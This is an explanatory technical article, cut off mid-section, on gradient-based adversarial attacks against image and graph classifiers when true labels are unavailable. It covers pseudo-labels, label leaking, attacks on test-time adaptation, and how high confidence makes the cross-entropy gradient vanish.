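# Attacking overconfident classifiers without true labels: pseudo-labels, zero gradients and the runner-up class

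## How gradient attacks use a label

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier put it in the wrong class. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts that a person hardly notices, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it wrongly. Most attacks compute how the model's loss, a number that measures its error, changes with each pixel, and then move every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Computing the loss requires a label. Attackers who do not know the true label commonly use the classifier's own prediction instead, but this can fail when the classifier is almost certain of its prediction, because the loss then barely changes with the input. One remedy is to target the class that the classifier ranks second.

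### From logits to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns one of K classes. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for each class, z_1 to z_K. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The predicted class is the class with the largest logit, the runner-up class is the one with the second-largest, and the difference between those two logits is the logit gap. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

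p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call the largest of these probabilities the classifier's confidence. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen label y:

L(x, y) = −log p_y = log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)] − z_y

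It is zero when the label has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and ships, and gives one photograph the logits 4, 2 and −1:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Cross-entropy if this class is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.876 | 0.13 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.118 | 2.13 |
| Ship | −1 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 5.13 |

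The predicted class is cat, the runner-up is dog, and the logit gap is 2. The last column gives the loss for the same photograph under three different labels. The network's output determines all three losses, but someone has to supply a label to select one, and the formula does not require that label to be true.

### One step and many steps

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute all the entries in a single backward pass using backpropagation, which training also uses. Attacks with full access to the model are called white-box attacks.

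An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one, so researchers limit the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original. The most common limit, the ℓ∞ bound, lets each pixel value change by at most ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of image classifiers built to resist attacks, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 brightness levels, so 8/255 is a shift of eight levels. The benchmark also has a track that limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5. These limits are meant to be small enough that the true class stays the same.

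The simplest attack under an ℓ∞ bound is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight line near x. Write g for the input gradient and δ for the perturbation. Then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

Each term is largest when δ_i uses up the whole allowance ε and has the same sign as g_i. So the attack sets

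x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

and the loss rises, on this approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

A change of eight brightness levels can do a lot of damage. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that small changes add up across the image, so a linear score with n weights of average size m can move by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If the logit gap behaved like a linear score with weights of average size 0.05, a perturbation of 8/255 could shift it by about 4.8, ignoring the edges of the pixel range, while the gap in the cat photograph was only 2. In their experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, FGSM made one network err on 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

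FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. A gradient with entries around a billionth therefore produces the same step as one with the same signs and entries in the thousands. An entry of exactly zero has no sign, so FGSM leaves its pixel unchanged.

A single step trusts the straight-line approximation all the way to the edge of the allowed region. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly describes FGSM as a method built for speed, with no claim to find the best perturbation. The natural refinement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and clipped the result back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,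 identified this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss, and the name stuck. Its update rule is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x^t, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ bound, the projection moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest permitted value, and moves any pixel outside the valid brightness range back inside it. The attacker often starts from a random point within the limit and may run the procedure several times. The label y stays the same throughout.

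Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds high losses by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at distinct points with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better. Their evidence is for losses computed with the true label, and it doesn't rule out isolated points with higher loss.

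PGD usually completely defeats a network that wasn't trained to resist attacks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked a small network that correctly classified 91.61% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. After 20 steps with ε = 0.1 and three random starts, the network classified none of the 10,000 images correctly. A network of the same design that was trained on attacked images correctly classified 86.02% of the unaltered images and 72.98% under the same attack. These results come from one small architecture on an easy dataset, but they show the usual pattern.

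### Away from a label, or towards one

Everything so far climbs the loss of a given label. An attack of this kind is untargeted: it drives the input away from y, and any other class will do as the result. A targeted attack picks a class t and drives the input towards it, by descending the loss of t. In the update rule, two things change. The target t replaces y, and the plus sign in front of the step becomes a minus:

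x^(t+1) = Π( x^t − α · sign(∇ₓL(x^t, t)) )

The t in the superscripts is the step number, and the t inside the loss is the target class. For the cat photograph, an untargeted attack with the label cat starts from a loss of 0.13 and tries to increase it. A targeted attack tries to decrease the loss for its target class, which starts at 2.13 for dog and 5.13 for ship.

Some adversaries care which mistake the classifier makes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker wants to pass off a malicious program as harmless but may have no interest in the reverse. Kurakin and colleagues instead wanted to produce more striking errors. ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the class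 to which the network gave the lowest probability, to produce errors such as labeling a dog as an airplane.

An attacker who wants any misclassification can also use a targeted attack, because the classifier is wrong whenever it assigns the input to a class t that is not the true class. The choice between increasing the loss for the true class and decreasing the loss for t then depends only on which gradient works better.

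### High confidence and overconfidence

In the strict sense, a classifier is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, we would expect 80 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 to be right. They found that a 110-layer network of the time was markedly overconfident on CIFAR-100, while a much older 5-layer design was not. Their explanation was that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can still lower the cross-entropy by raising the confidence. This finding concerns the networks of 2017 and may not hold for later ones.

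People loosely call a classifier overconfident when its top probability is extremely close to 1, whether or not its accuracy justifies that confidence.

High confidence is not the same as overconfidence. A classifier that is 99.99% confident and right 99.99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while one that is 60% confident and right 40% of the time is badly overconfident, even though it is far from certain. Confidence can also change without affecting accuracy. Multiplying the three logits of the cat photograph by five gives 20, 10 and −5. The predicted class is still cat, but the confidence rises from 0.876 to about 0.99995. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single constant, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this changes the confidence of the predictions but not their accuracy.

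**A gradient attack depends on a classifier's confidence, regardless of its accuracy.** The attack computes its gradient from the weights, the input and the supplied label, so accuracy, which depends on the true classes of many inputs, doesn't enter the computation. If a network gives a photograph a 99.99999% probability of being a cat, the gradient of the loss with the label "cat" is the same whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. The failure of attacks on "overconfident" classifiers therefore comes from high confidence, and attacks on a well-calibrated classifier with an easy task are just as prone to it.

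Calibration is still a rough guide to where gradient attacks may have trouble. Croce and colleagues report that the robust models in their collection, those trained to withstand attacks, are significantly underconfident. If such a model is right on 90% of its inputs, its average confidence is below 90%, so it cannot be near-certain about all of them, though it may be about some.

### Keeping score with and without true labels

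The standard measure of an attack's effect is robust accuracy, the share of inputs whose true label the classifier still predicts after the attack. Croce and colleagues' strict definition requires the classifier to be right for every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute that exactly for networks of realistic size, so evaluators run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. The result is an upper bound, because a weak attack misses some perturbations that would fool the classifier, which then looks more robust than it is.

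*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects accuracy figures for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. On average, the models correctly classify 87.49% of unaltered images and 53.44% of attacked ones. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%.

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under attack. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) calls this the "fooling ratio". The attacker computes it by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after the attack. This doesn't require true labels, whereas computing robust accuracy directly does.

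The choice of label determines what counts as success. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish a changed prediction from a prediction that disagrees with the true class of the original input. They show that a changed prediction guarantees an error if the classifier was right about the original input and the perturbation was too small to change the true class. Limits on ε are meant to ensure the second condition. The first fails whenever the classifier had already misclassified the input, and changing the prediction may then make it correct.

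Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and an attack flips 700 predictions, 650 that were correct and 50 that were wrong. The flip rate is 70%. Robust accuracy is 25%, because 250 of the 900 correct predictions remain and the other 100 images were already misclassified. An attacker who knows only the flip rate can still conclude that robust accuracy is at most 100 − 70 = 30%, because every correct prediction that remains is an unflipped one. If the attacker also knows from published figures that the classifier is normally right 90% of the time, they can conclude that robust accuracy is at least 90 − 70 = 20%. The two bounds are equal only when the classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

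This matters because both evaluators and adversaries run these attacks. Evaluators want to know how robust a classifier is. They typically work on a test set that comes with true labels, so they can use the true label in the loss and report robust accuracy at the end. An adversary wants the classifier to fail on inputs of the adversary's choosing. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the adversary knows everything about the model's inner workings, but such an adversary may still not know the true labels. Diochnos and colleagues list access to the classifier and access to the true classes as separate features of an attack.

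The adversary often knows the true label. The author of a malicious program knows that it is malicious, and anyone can recognize a cat in a photograph. The adversary lacks the label when there are thousands of unsorted images to attack, or when it takes an expert to determine the true class, as with a medical scan. FGSM and PGD still require a value for y in these cases, so the adversary has to get one another way.

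## What an attacker uses in place of true labels

A pseudo-label is a label that the attacker constructs to stand in for the unknown true one. It takes the place of y in the loss, and the rest of FGSM or PGD stays as it was. Most often it is the class that the attacked model predicts for the unaltered input x:

ŷ = the class k with the largest logit z_k(x)

The attacker computes ŷ only once, before the first step, because updating it after each step could undo the attack. Once the classifier labeled a picture of a cat "dog", ŷ would also change to "dog", and the next step would push the picture away from "dog", quite possibly back to "cat".

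### Kinds of pseudo-label

An attacker can easily get the predicted class by running the classifier on the input, or by sending the input to someone else's classifier and reading the answer. This label is wrong exactly when the classifier is wrong, so its accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs, which is often public. For example, the robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's collection would mislabel about one image in eight on average. If the attacker only wants to change predictions, though, the predicted class is the right label by definition.

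An attacker with little or no access to the victim model can train a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the victim, and use its predictions as labels. Training the surrogate requires either data like the victim's training data or a record of the victim's outputs for a set of queries. The attacker often needs a surrogate anyway to compute gradients. The surrogate's labels can fail because both models make the same mistake or because its prediction differs from the victim's. Suppose the surrogate classifies the cat photograph from the previous section as a dog. An untargeted attack with the label "dog" would lower the dog logit relative to the others, and the victim, which already predicted "cat", might only become more confident.

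Cluster assignments require only a large enough collection of inputs, with no classifier or labels. A clustering algorithm sorts the inputs into groups of similar items, and each input's group number serves as its label. The numbers are arbitrary, so group 3 has no connection to the victim's class 3. The attacker therefore can't use them directly in the victim's loss, but can train a surrogate to tell the groups apart and attack the surrogate instead. The labels are wrong wherever the groups don't match the classes, for example if the algorithm separates light photographs from dark ones and puts cats in both groups.

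The attacker can also keep the model's full probability vector instead of only its top class. Write q_k for the probability of class k at the unaltered input and p_k(x′) for its probability at the altered input x′. The loss becomes a weighted average of the cross-entropies of all the classes:

L(x′, q) = −[q_1 log p_1(x′) + q_2 log p_2(x′) + … + q_K log p_K(x′)]

For the cat photograph, the weights are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the loss starts at 0.40. The attacker needs every probability, which a classifier behind an online service may not return. The vector carries over the model's mistakes but reduces their effect. If the model gives 0.55 to a wrong class and 0.40 to the true one, the true class still has a weight of 0.40 in the loss, so the attack still pushes the image away from it.

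That advantage disappears when the model is nearly certain. Multiplying the cat photograph's logits by five, as in the previous section, makes the vector nearly identical to the plain label "cat". The gradient of the loss is also zero at the unaltered input, so the attack has to start from a random point nearby.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio gave an early argument for using the predicted class, even though they had all the true labels. They studied adversarial training on ImageNet, in which a network learns from attacked images alongside ordinary ones. They trained the Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images and replaced 16 images in each batch with attacked versions, drawing ε at random for each image up to 16 brightness levels. After about 150,000 training steps, they measured accuracy on 50,000 images the network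 had not trained on.

One network met FGSM images built from the true label, both in training and in the test. Another met images from a one-step targeted attack towards the class that the network considered least likely, which makes no use of the true label. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly, with ε in brightness levels:

| Attack in training and test | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
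|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, by 12.1 percentage points at ε = 8. The attack must therefore have turned at least 6,050 wrong predictions into right ones, more than half of the 11,700 images the network originally misclassified.

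Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. They say a label has leaked when the model correctly classifies an adversarial image built from the true label but misclassifies a corresponding image built without that label. They believe the change a one-step attack makes is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it. The pattern of pluses and minuses that FGSM adds to the pixels depends on y, so it can carry information about the true class that the network failed to extract from the original image.

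The predicted class depends only on the image and the weights, so a perturbation built from it adds no information about the true class and can't leak the label in this way. The same is true of the least likely class.

The effect is much weaker on easy data. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older adversarially trained network for MNIST's handwritten digits and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than label leaking corrected, which they think is why nobody had noticed the effect before.

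"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" advises against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness, and recommends replacing the true label with the model's most likely predicted class. As an alternative, it suggests the model's full vector of class probabilities, an idea it credits to earlier work by Miyato and colleagues.

That advice was about measurement, and the same paper found that the predicted class worked badly for training. Kurakin and colleagues compared networks after 90,000 training steps by testing them on FGSM images made with the true label at ε = 8. A network trained on FGSM images made with the predicted class classified 40.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training. Networks trained on one-step attacks towards a random class or the least likely class reached 76.5% and 76.2%, respectively. Kurakin and colleagues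 therefore recommended using the random or least likely class for training.

Kurakin and colleagues report that label leaking vanishes with iterative attacks, presumably because the result of many steps is more varied and harder to predict. Their main table on leaking covers only one-step attacks, but another experiment is consistent with the claim. They used the true label in a ten-step attack, at ε = 8, on a network trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 23.5%, slightly below the 26.4% of a network with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network had never trained on images built from true labels, so the experiment doesn't test leaking directly.

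An evaluator who runs PGD on a labelled test set therefore doesn't need to avoid the true labels to prevent label leaking. PGD needs a pseudo-label only when the true label is missing.

### Graphs in which most nodes have no label

Much of the research on graph neural networks deals with missing labels. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using the features of each node and its neighbours. Often only a small share of the nodes have labels, and the attacker wants to cause errors on the others. The attacker typically adds or removes links between nodes instead of changing pixels.

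In Mettack, a 2019 attack, the attacker has the labelled training nodes but not the victim's weights. The attacker trains a surrogate on those nodes and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for the remaining nodes. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) reports that Mettack performs best when it raises the loss on these pseudo-labels.

The method is still in use. In *Attack by Unlearning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) consider an attacker who plants nodes in a graph, such as fake accounts in a social network, and asks for their deletion after the owner has trained a model on the graph. Privacy law obliges the owner to comply. Retraining the model takes a lot of computation, so the owner removes the nodes' influence with an approximate update. The attacker has designed the nodes so that this update damages the model's predictions for the remaining nodes.

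The attacker sees the graph but not the victim's weights or outputs. The attack must make the loss on the unlabelled nodes high after the planted nodes are deleted, but keep it low after other people's deletions to avoid suspicion. Both goals require labels for the unlabelled nodes, which the attacker gets from a surrogate model. Without any attack, Zhang and colleagues' victim network correctly classified 85.0% of the test nodes in Cora, a standard citation graph, so an equally accurate surrogate would mislabel about 15% of them.

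Zhan and Pei's own attack does without the training labels as well. Their attacker knows the links and the node features, and nothing about the victim's weights, training set or true labels. The attack runs as follows:

1. Spectral clustering, which groups nodes according to their similarity, gives every node a cluster number as its pseudo-label.
2. The attacker trains a simplified surrogate network on these labels, using a random set of nodes.
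3. The attacker divides the nodes into five parts, trains a network on each part in turn, and lets it predict labels for the other four parts.
4. For each possible change to a link, the attacker computes how much the change would raise the loss on those predicted labels, and adds up the five results. Changes on which the five parts disagree too much drop out.
5. The attacker makes the single change with the highest total and repeats the last two steps until the budget of changes runs out.

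The attack is not allowed to link nodes whose features have too little in common, because a defender could easily spot such links. The table shows the share of nodes that the victim misclassified after changes amounting to 40% of the original number of links. Cora has 2,485 nodes and Cora-ML, a related graph, has 2,810, both in seven classes.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Random new links | 25.77% | 30.78% |
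| Cut links within clusters, add links between them | 25.69% | 34.10% |
| Mettack with cluster labels | 26.82% | 36.81% |
| Zhan and Pei's attack | 28.98% | 45.10% |

Cluster labels are good enough to support an attack, but the gain over random links is only about 3 points on Cora, compared with 14 on Cora-ML. Zhan and Pei don't report how well the clusters match the true classes, but the attack in the second row provides some indirect evidence because it depends on the clusters alone. If the clusters matched the classes well, cutting links inside classes and adding links across them should do more harm than adding links at random. On Cora it made no difference, which suggests that the clusters there were a poor guide to the classes, although the ban on linking dissimilar nodes may also have weakened the attack.

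The original Mettack, which knows the training labels, outperformed the version with cluster labels mostly because it also knew which nodes the victim would train on. With changes to 20% of the links in Cora, the original raised the victim's error to about 44%, while the version with cluster labels raised it to 22.58%. The original concentrated its changes around the training nodes, and when Zhan and Pei trained the victim on a different set of nodes, the error under the original attack dropped to 19.5%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

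### Models that adapt to unlabelled test data

Test-time adaptation is a way to handle inputs that differ from the training data, such as foggy photographs given to a classifier trained on clear ones. The deployed model updates itself on each incoming batch, without labels, before classifying it. The simplest method, test-time batch normalisation, recalculates the means and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal values. Other methods also adjust some of the weights, as TENT does to make the model's predictions more certain. Researchers usually test these methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are versions of standard image datasets with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and snow.

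Because the model adapts to the whole batch, one person's images can affect the predictions for another's. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this with their Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker adds malicious images to a batch and optimises them with PGD so that the adapted model misclassifies the unaltered benign images. The attacker can read the model's current weights and the other images in the batch, perhaps with the help of an insider.

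Wu and colleagues say they assume access only to unlabelled test data. This fits their targeted attack, which makes the model assign a chosen image to a chosen wrong class. The attacker must choose that class and know it is wrong, but needs no other label. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials on ImageNet-C against each of six adaptation methods.

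By contrast, the formula for the indiscriminate version, which tries to raise the error rate on all benign images, contains the correct labels of those images. So does the formula for a third version, which attacks one image while keeping the predictions for the others accurate. With 40 malicious images out of 200, the indiscriminate attack raised the error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C images from 10.73% to 28.02% under test-time batch normalisation. These experiments set no limit on ε, so the malicious images could take any valid pixel values.

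An outsider would have neither the other users' images nor their labels. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore restricted the attacker to the model's original weights and to images that the attacker submits. The attacker can start from public images, whose true labels are available, and so does not need pseudo-labels. The attacker does not have the model's current state, so after each submission they adjust a surrogate model to reproduce the probabilities that the victim returned.

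The surrogate worked almost as well as the victim's actual weights. One of Su and colleagues' attacks pushes each malicious image towards a likely wrong class. With gradients from the surrogate, it produced an average error rate of 42.0% on CIFAR-10-C across three adaptation methods. The rate was 45.5% with the victim's actual weights and 27.7% with the outdated original weights. The Distribution Invading Attack did worse under these rules. Su and colleagues adapted it to use only the attacker's own images, and it raised the average error across seven methods from 18.28% to 20.05%. It had a marked effect only on TENT, where the error rose from 19.72% to 26.04%.

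Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, kept the insider but took away the labels. They point out that an insider would see the model's predictions, not the true classes. They ran the indiscriminate attack once with true labels and once with predicted ones, and compared both with an attack of their own, the Feature Collapse Attack, which uses no true labels. Each batch held 200 images, of which 40 were malicious, with ε = 8/255 and 100 attack steps. These are the error rates on benign images under test-time batch normalisation:

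| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.98% | 51.44% | 43.78% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, true labels | 34.11% | 64.21% | 51.54% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, predicted labels | 21.04% | 52.21% | 46.29% |
| Feature Collapse Attack | 38.87% | 64.03% | 51.06% |

With predicted labels, the Distribution Invading Attack loses nearly all its effect on the two CIFAR sets and most of it on ImageNet-C. The Feature Collapse Attack beats the Distribution Invading Attack with true labels by almost 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and comes within half a point of it on the other two sets. Four other adaptation methods gave broadly similar results. Rifat and colleagues found that using the full probability vector was about as ineffective as using the predicted class.

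The Feature Collapse Attack works on an image's features, the values in the network's last layer before the logits. It pushes the features of each benign image away from the average for its predicted class and towards the average of the whole batch. It also pushes them away from their values before the model adapted to the malicious images, and gives this last push more weight when the model is more confident.

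The attack needs no true labels, but it uses predicted labels to compute the class averages. Pushing features away from their class average contributes little by itself. On CIFAR-10-C, again under test-time batch normalisation, it raised the error only from 19.98% to 21.21%. Pushing features away from their earlier position, which compares an image with itself and not with any class, raised the error to 34.33%. All the parts of the loss together gave the 38.87% in the table. Not every attack without true labels is this effective. TePA, an older attack that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible and so needs no label either, reached only 21.11%.

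Rifat and colleagues say that pseudo-labels fail because the test images differ from the training images, so the model often mislabels them. They don't report how accurate the pseudo-labels were, but the error rates without an attack allow a rough estimate. If the pseudo-labels were about as accurate as the adapted model's predictions, some 80% were correct on CIFAR-10-C, 49% on CIFAR-100-C and 56% on ImageNet-C. With pseudo-labels, the attack caused about 8%, 6% and 32%, respectively, of the extra error it caused with true labels.

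Those numbers fit the explanation poorly. The attack kept a far smaller share of its strength on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C, even though the predicted labels were worse on ImageNet-C. About four in five predicted labels on CIFAR-10-C were probably right, and for those images the loss is the same whether the attacker uses the true label or the predicted one, so one would expect the attack to keep much of its strength.

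The model's confidence is another possible cause. Where the model is nearly certain, the loss for the predicted class barely responds to changes in the input. True labels give a large loss, and usually a strong gradient, on every image that the model confidently gets wrong, and using predicted labels instead removes these large losses and gradients. Rifat and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of weak gradients.

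## How the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero

Pixels affect the loss through the logits, so the size of the input gradient depends on how sensitive the logits are to the pixels and how sensitive the loss is to the logits. When the label is the predicted class, high confidence makes the loss less sensitive to the logits.

### Probabilities minus the label

The cross-entropy with label y is log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)] − z_y. The derivative of its first term with respect to the logit z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_k. The second term adds −1 if k is the label and nothing otherwise. So

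∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 if k = y, and p_k if k ≠ y

The gradient is thus the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the labeled class and a 0 for every other class. For the cat photograph with the label "cat", it is (0.876, 0.118, 0.006) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.124, 0.118, 0.006). The entries always sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or, therefore, the loss.

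The chain rule turns this into the input gradient by multiplying each entry by the gradient of its logit, ∇ₓz_k, and adding up the results. Since p_y − 1 is minus the sum of the other probabilities, the label's term can be shared out among the other classes:

∇ₓL = Σ_(j≠y) p_j ∇ₓ(z_j − z_y)

The cross-entropy gradient is a sum over every class other than the label. Each class's term is the direction that raises its logit relative to the label's, weighted by that class's probability. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive this sum for a correctly classified input. They single out the runner-up's term because an untargeted attack succeeds once any other logit exceeds the label's, and the runner-up's logit is the closest.

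The weights add up to 1 − p_y. If the model assigns the label a probability near 1, they are all close to zero. If the model confidently predicts a different class, they add up to nearly 1. At the unaltered input, this can happen with a true label but not with a predicted one.

### How fast the gradient shrinks

Number the classes so that class 1 is the predicted class and class 2 the runner-up, and write Δ for the logit gap z_1 − z_2. Let S be the sum of exp(z_j − z_1) over all classes except class 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_1) gives

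1 − p_1 = S / (1 + S)

The runner-up contributes e^(−Δ) to S, and no other class contributes more, so S lies between e^(−Δ) and (K − 1)e^(−Δ). For large gaps, the total weight in the input gradient therefore falls roughly as e^(−Δ), or about tenfold for every 2.3 units added to the gap.

Take the logits 20, 2 and −5, with a gap of 18:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit − 20) | Probability | Gradient entry |
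|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 20 | 1 | 0.99999998476 | −1.524 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Runner-up | 2 | 1.523 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.523 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.523 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third | −5 | 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The entry for the predicted class is about 8 million times smaller than it was for the cat photograph. The runner-up now has 99.9% of the weight, so the input gradient is almost exactly 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1).

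Gaps of about this size occur on ordinary images. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) reports the largest logits that ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, gave to a few photographs. For an arctic fox, the top two were about 20 and 5, a gap of 15. For an apple, they were about 19 and 16, and the model was only 95% confident. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit much above 52.

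This decay assumes that the logits don't become more sensitive to the pixels at the same rate. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in a different setting, using gradients to score how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. It uses the predicted class's raw logit, whose gradient doesn't pass through softmax, instead of that class's cross-entropy, whose gradient can become very small when the model is confident.

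An increase in the logits' sensitivity to the input usually can't offset the exponential fall in the runner-up's probability. Multiplying the cat photograph's logits by five makes them five times as sensitive to every pixel, but it also widens the gap between the top two from 2 to 10. The runner-up's probability falls from 0.118 to 0.000045, so its contribution to the input gradient becomes more than 500 times smaller, even after the fivefold increase in sensitivity.

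### When the size matters

With unlimited numerical precision, the shrinking gradient would not stop FGSM or PGD, because they ignore the size of the gradient entries. For the logits 20, 2 and −5, their step would be practically the one that narrows the gap between the top class and the runner-up fastest. The shrinking would still affect attacks that use the gradient's size.

Plain gradient ascent moves each pixel by the step size times its gradient entry. Suppose z_2 − z_1 changes at a rate of 0.05 per unit of pixel value, as in the linear example of the first section. With a step size of 1, the pixel should move by 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a limit of 8/255 allows 0.031. In single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, a pixel at 0.5 wouldn't move, because the next number the format can represent is 6 × 10⁻⁸ higher and the sum rounds back to 0.5.

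Optimisers that rescale the gradient only partly protect against this. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running average of its size plus a small constant, often 10⁻⁸. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that the step keeps its full size only while the gradient is well above that constant. A gradient of e^(−Δ) falls to 10⁻⁸ at a gap of about 18.4, and at larger gaps the step also shrinks exponentially. The paper analyses training, but the same arithmetic applies to an attacker who updates a perturbation with Adam.

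The gradient's size also matters when the objective has several terms. Some attacks maximise the cross-entropy minus a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation, which keeps the change small. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the penalty's gradient for a pixel that has moved by δ is 0.02δ. Once the pixel has moved by 4 × 10⁻⁸, this exceeds the cross-entropy gradient of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The penalty then determines the sign of the total gradient, so even a sign step moves the pixel back towards its original value.

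The same happens when an attacker adds up gradients over many inputs, for example to find a single perturbation that fools the classifier on a collection of images. Suppose 999 images have the logits 20, 2 and −5, and the thousandth is the cat photograph. The cat photograph has a total weight of 0.124, and the other 999 together have 0.000015. If the logits of all the images are about equally sensitive to the pixels, the uncertain cat photograph outweighs the 999 confident images combined by a factor of about 8,000.

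Once the uncertain image has flipped, it needs no further change, but it dominates the sum even more because its weight rises towards 1 as the probability of its original label falls towards 0. An attacker can avoid this by capping each image's loss or dropping images that have already flipped, but the confident images still need a gradient large enough to use.

The indiscriminate version of the Distribution Invading Attack also sums losses over many images, so confidently classified images would contribute almost nothing to its objective if the attacker used predicted labels.

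### When the predicted class's entry rounds to zero

Computers store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸ with full accuracy, but the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. It can therefore store 10⁻⁸ by itself, but 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1.

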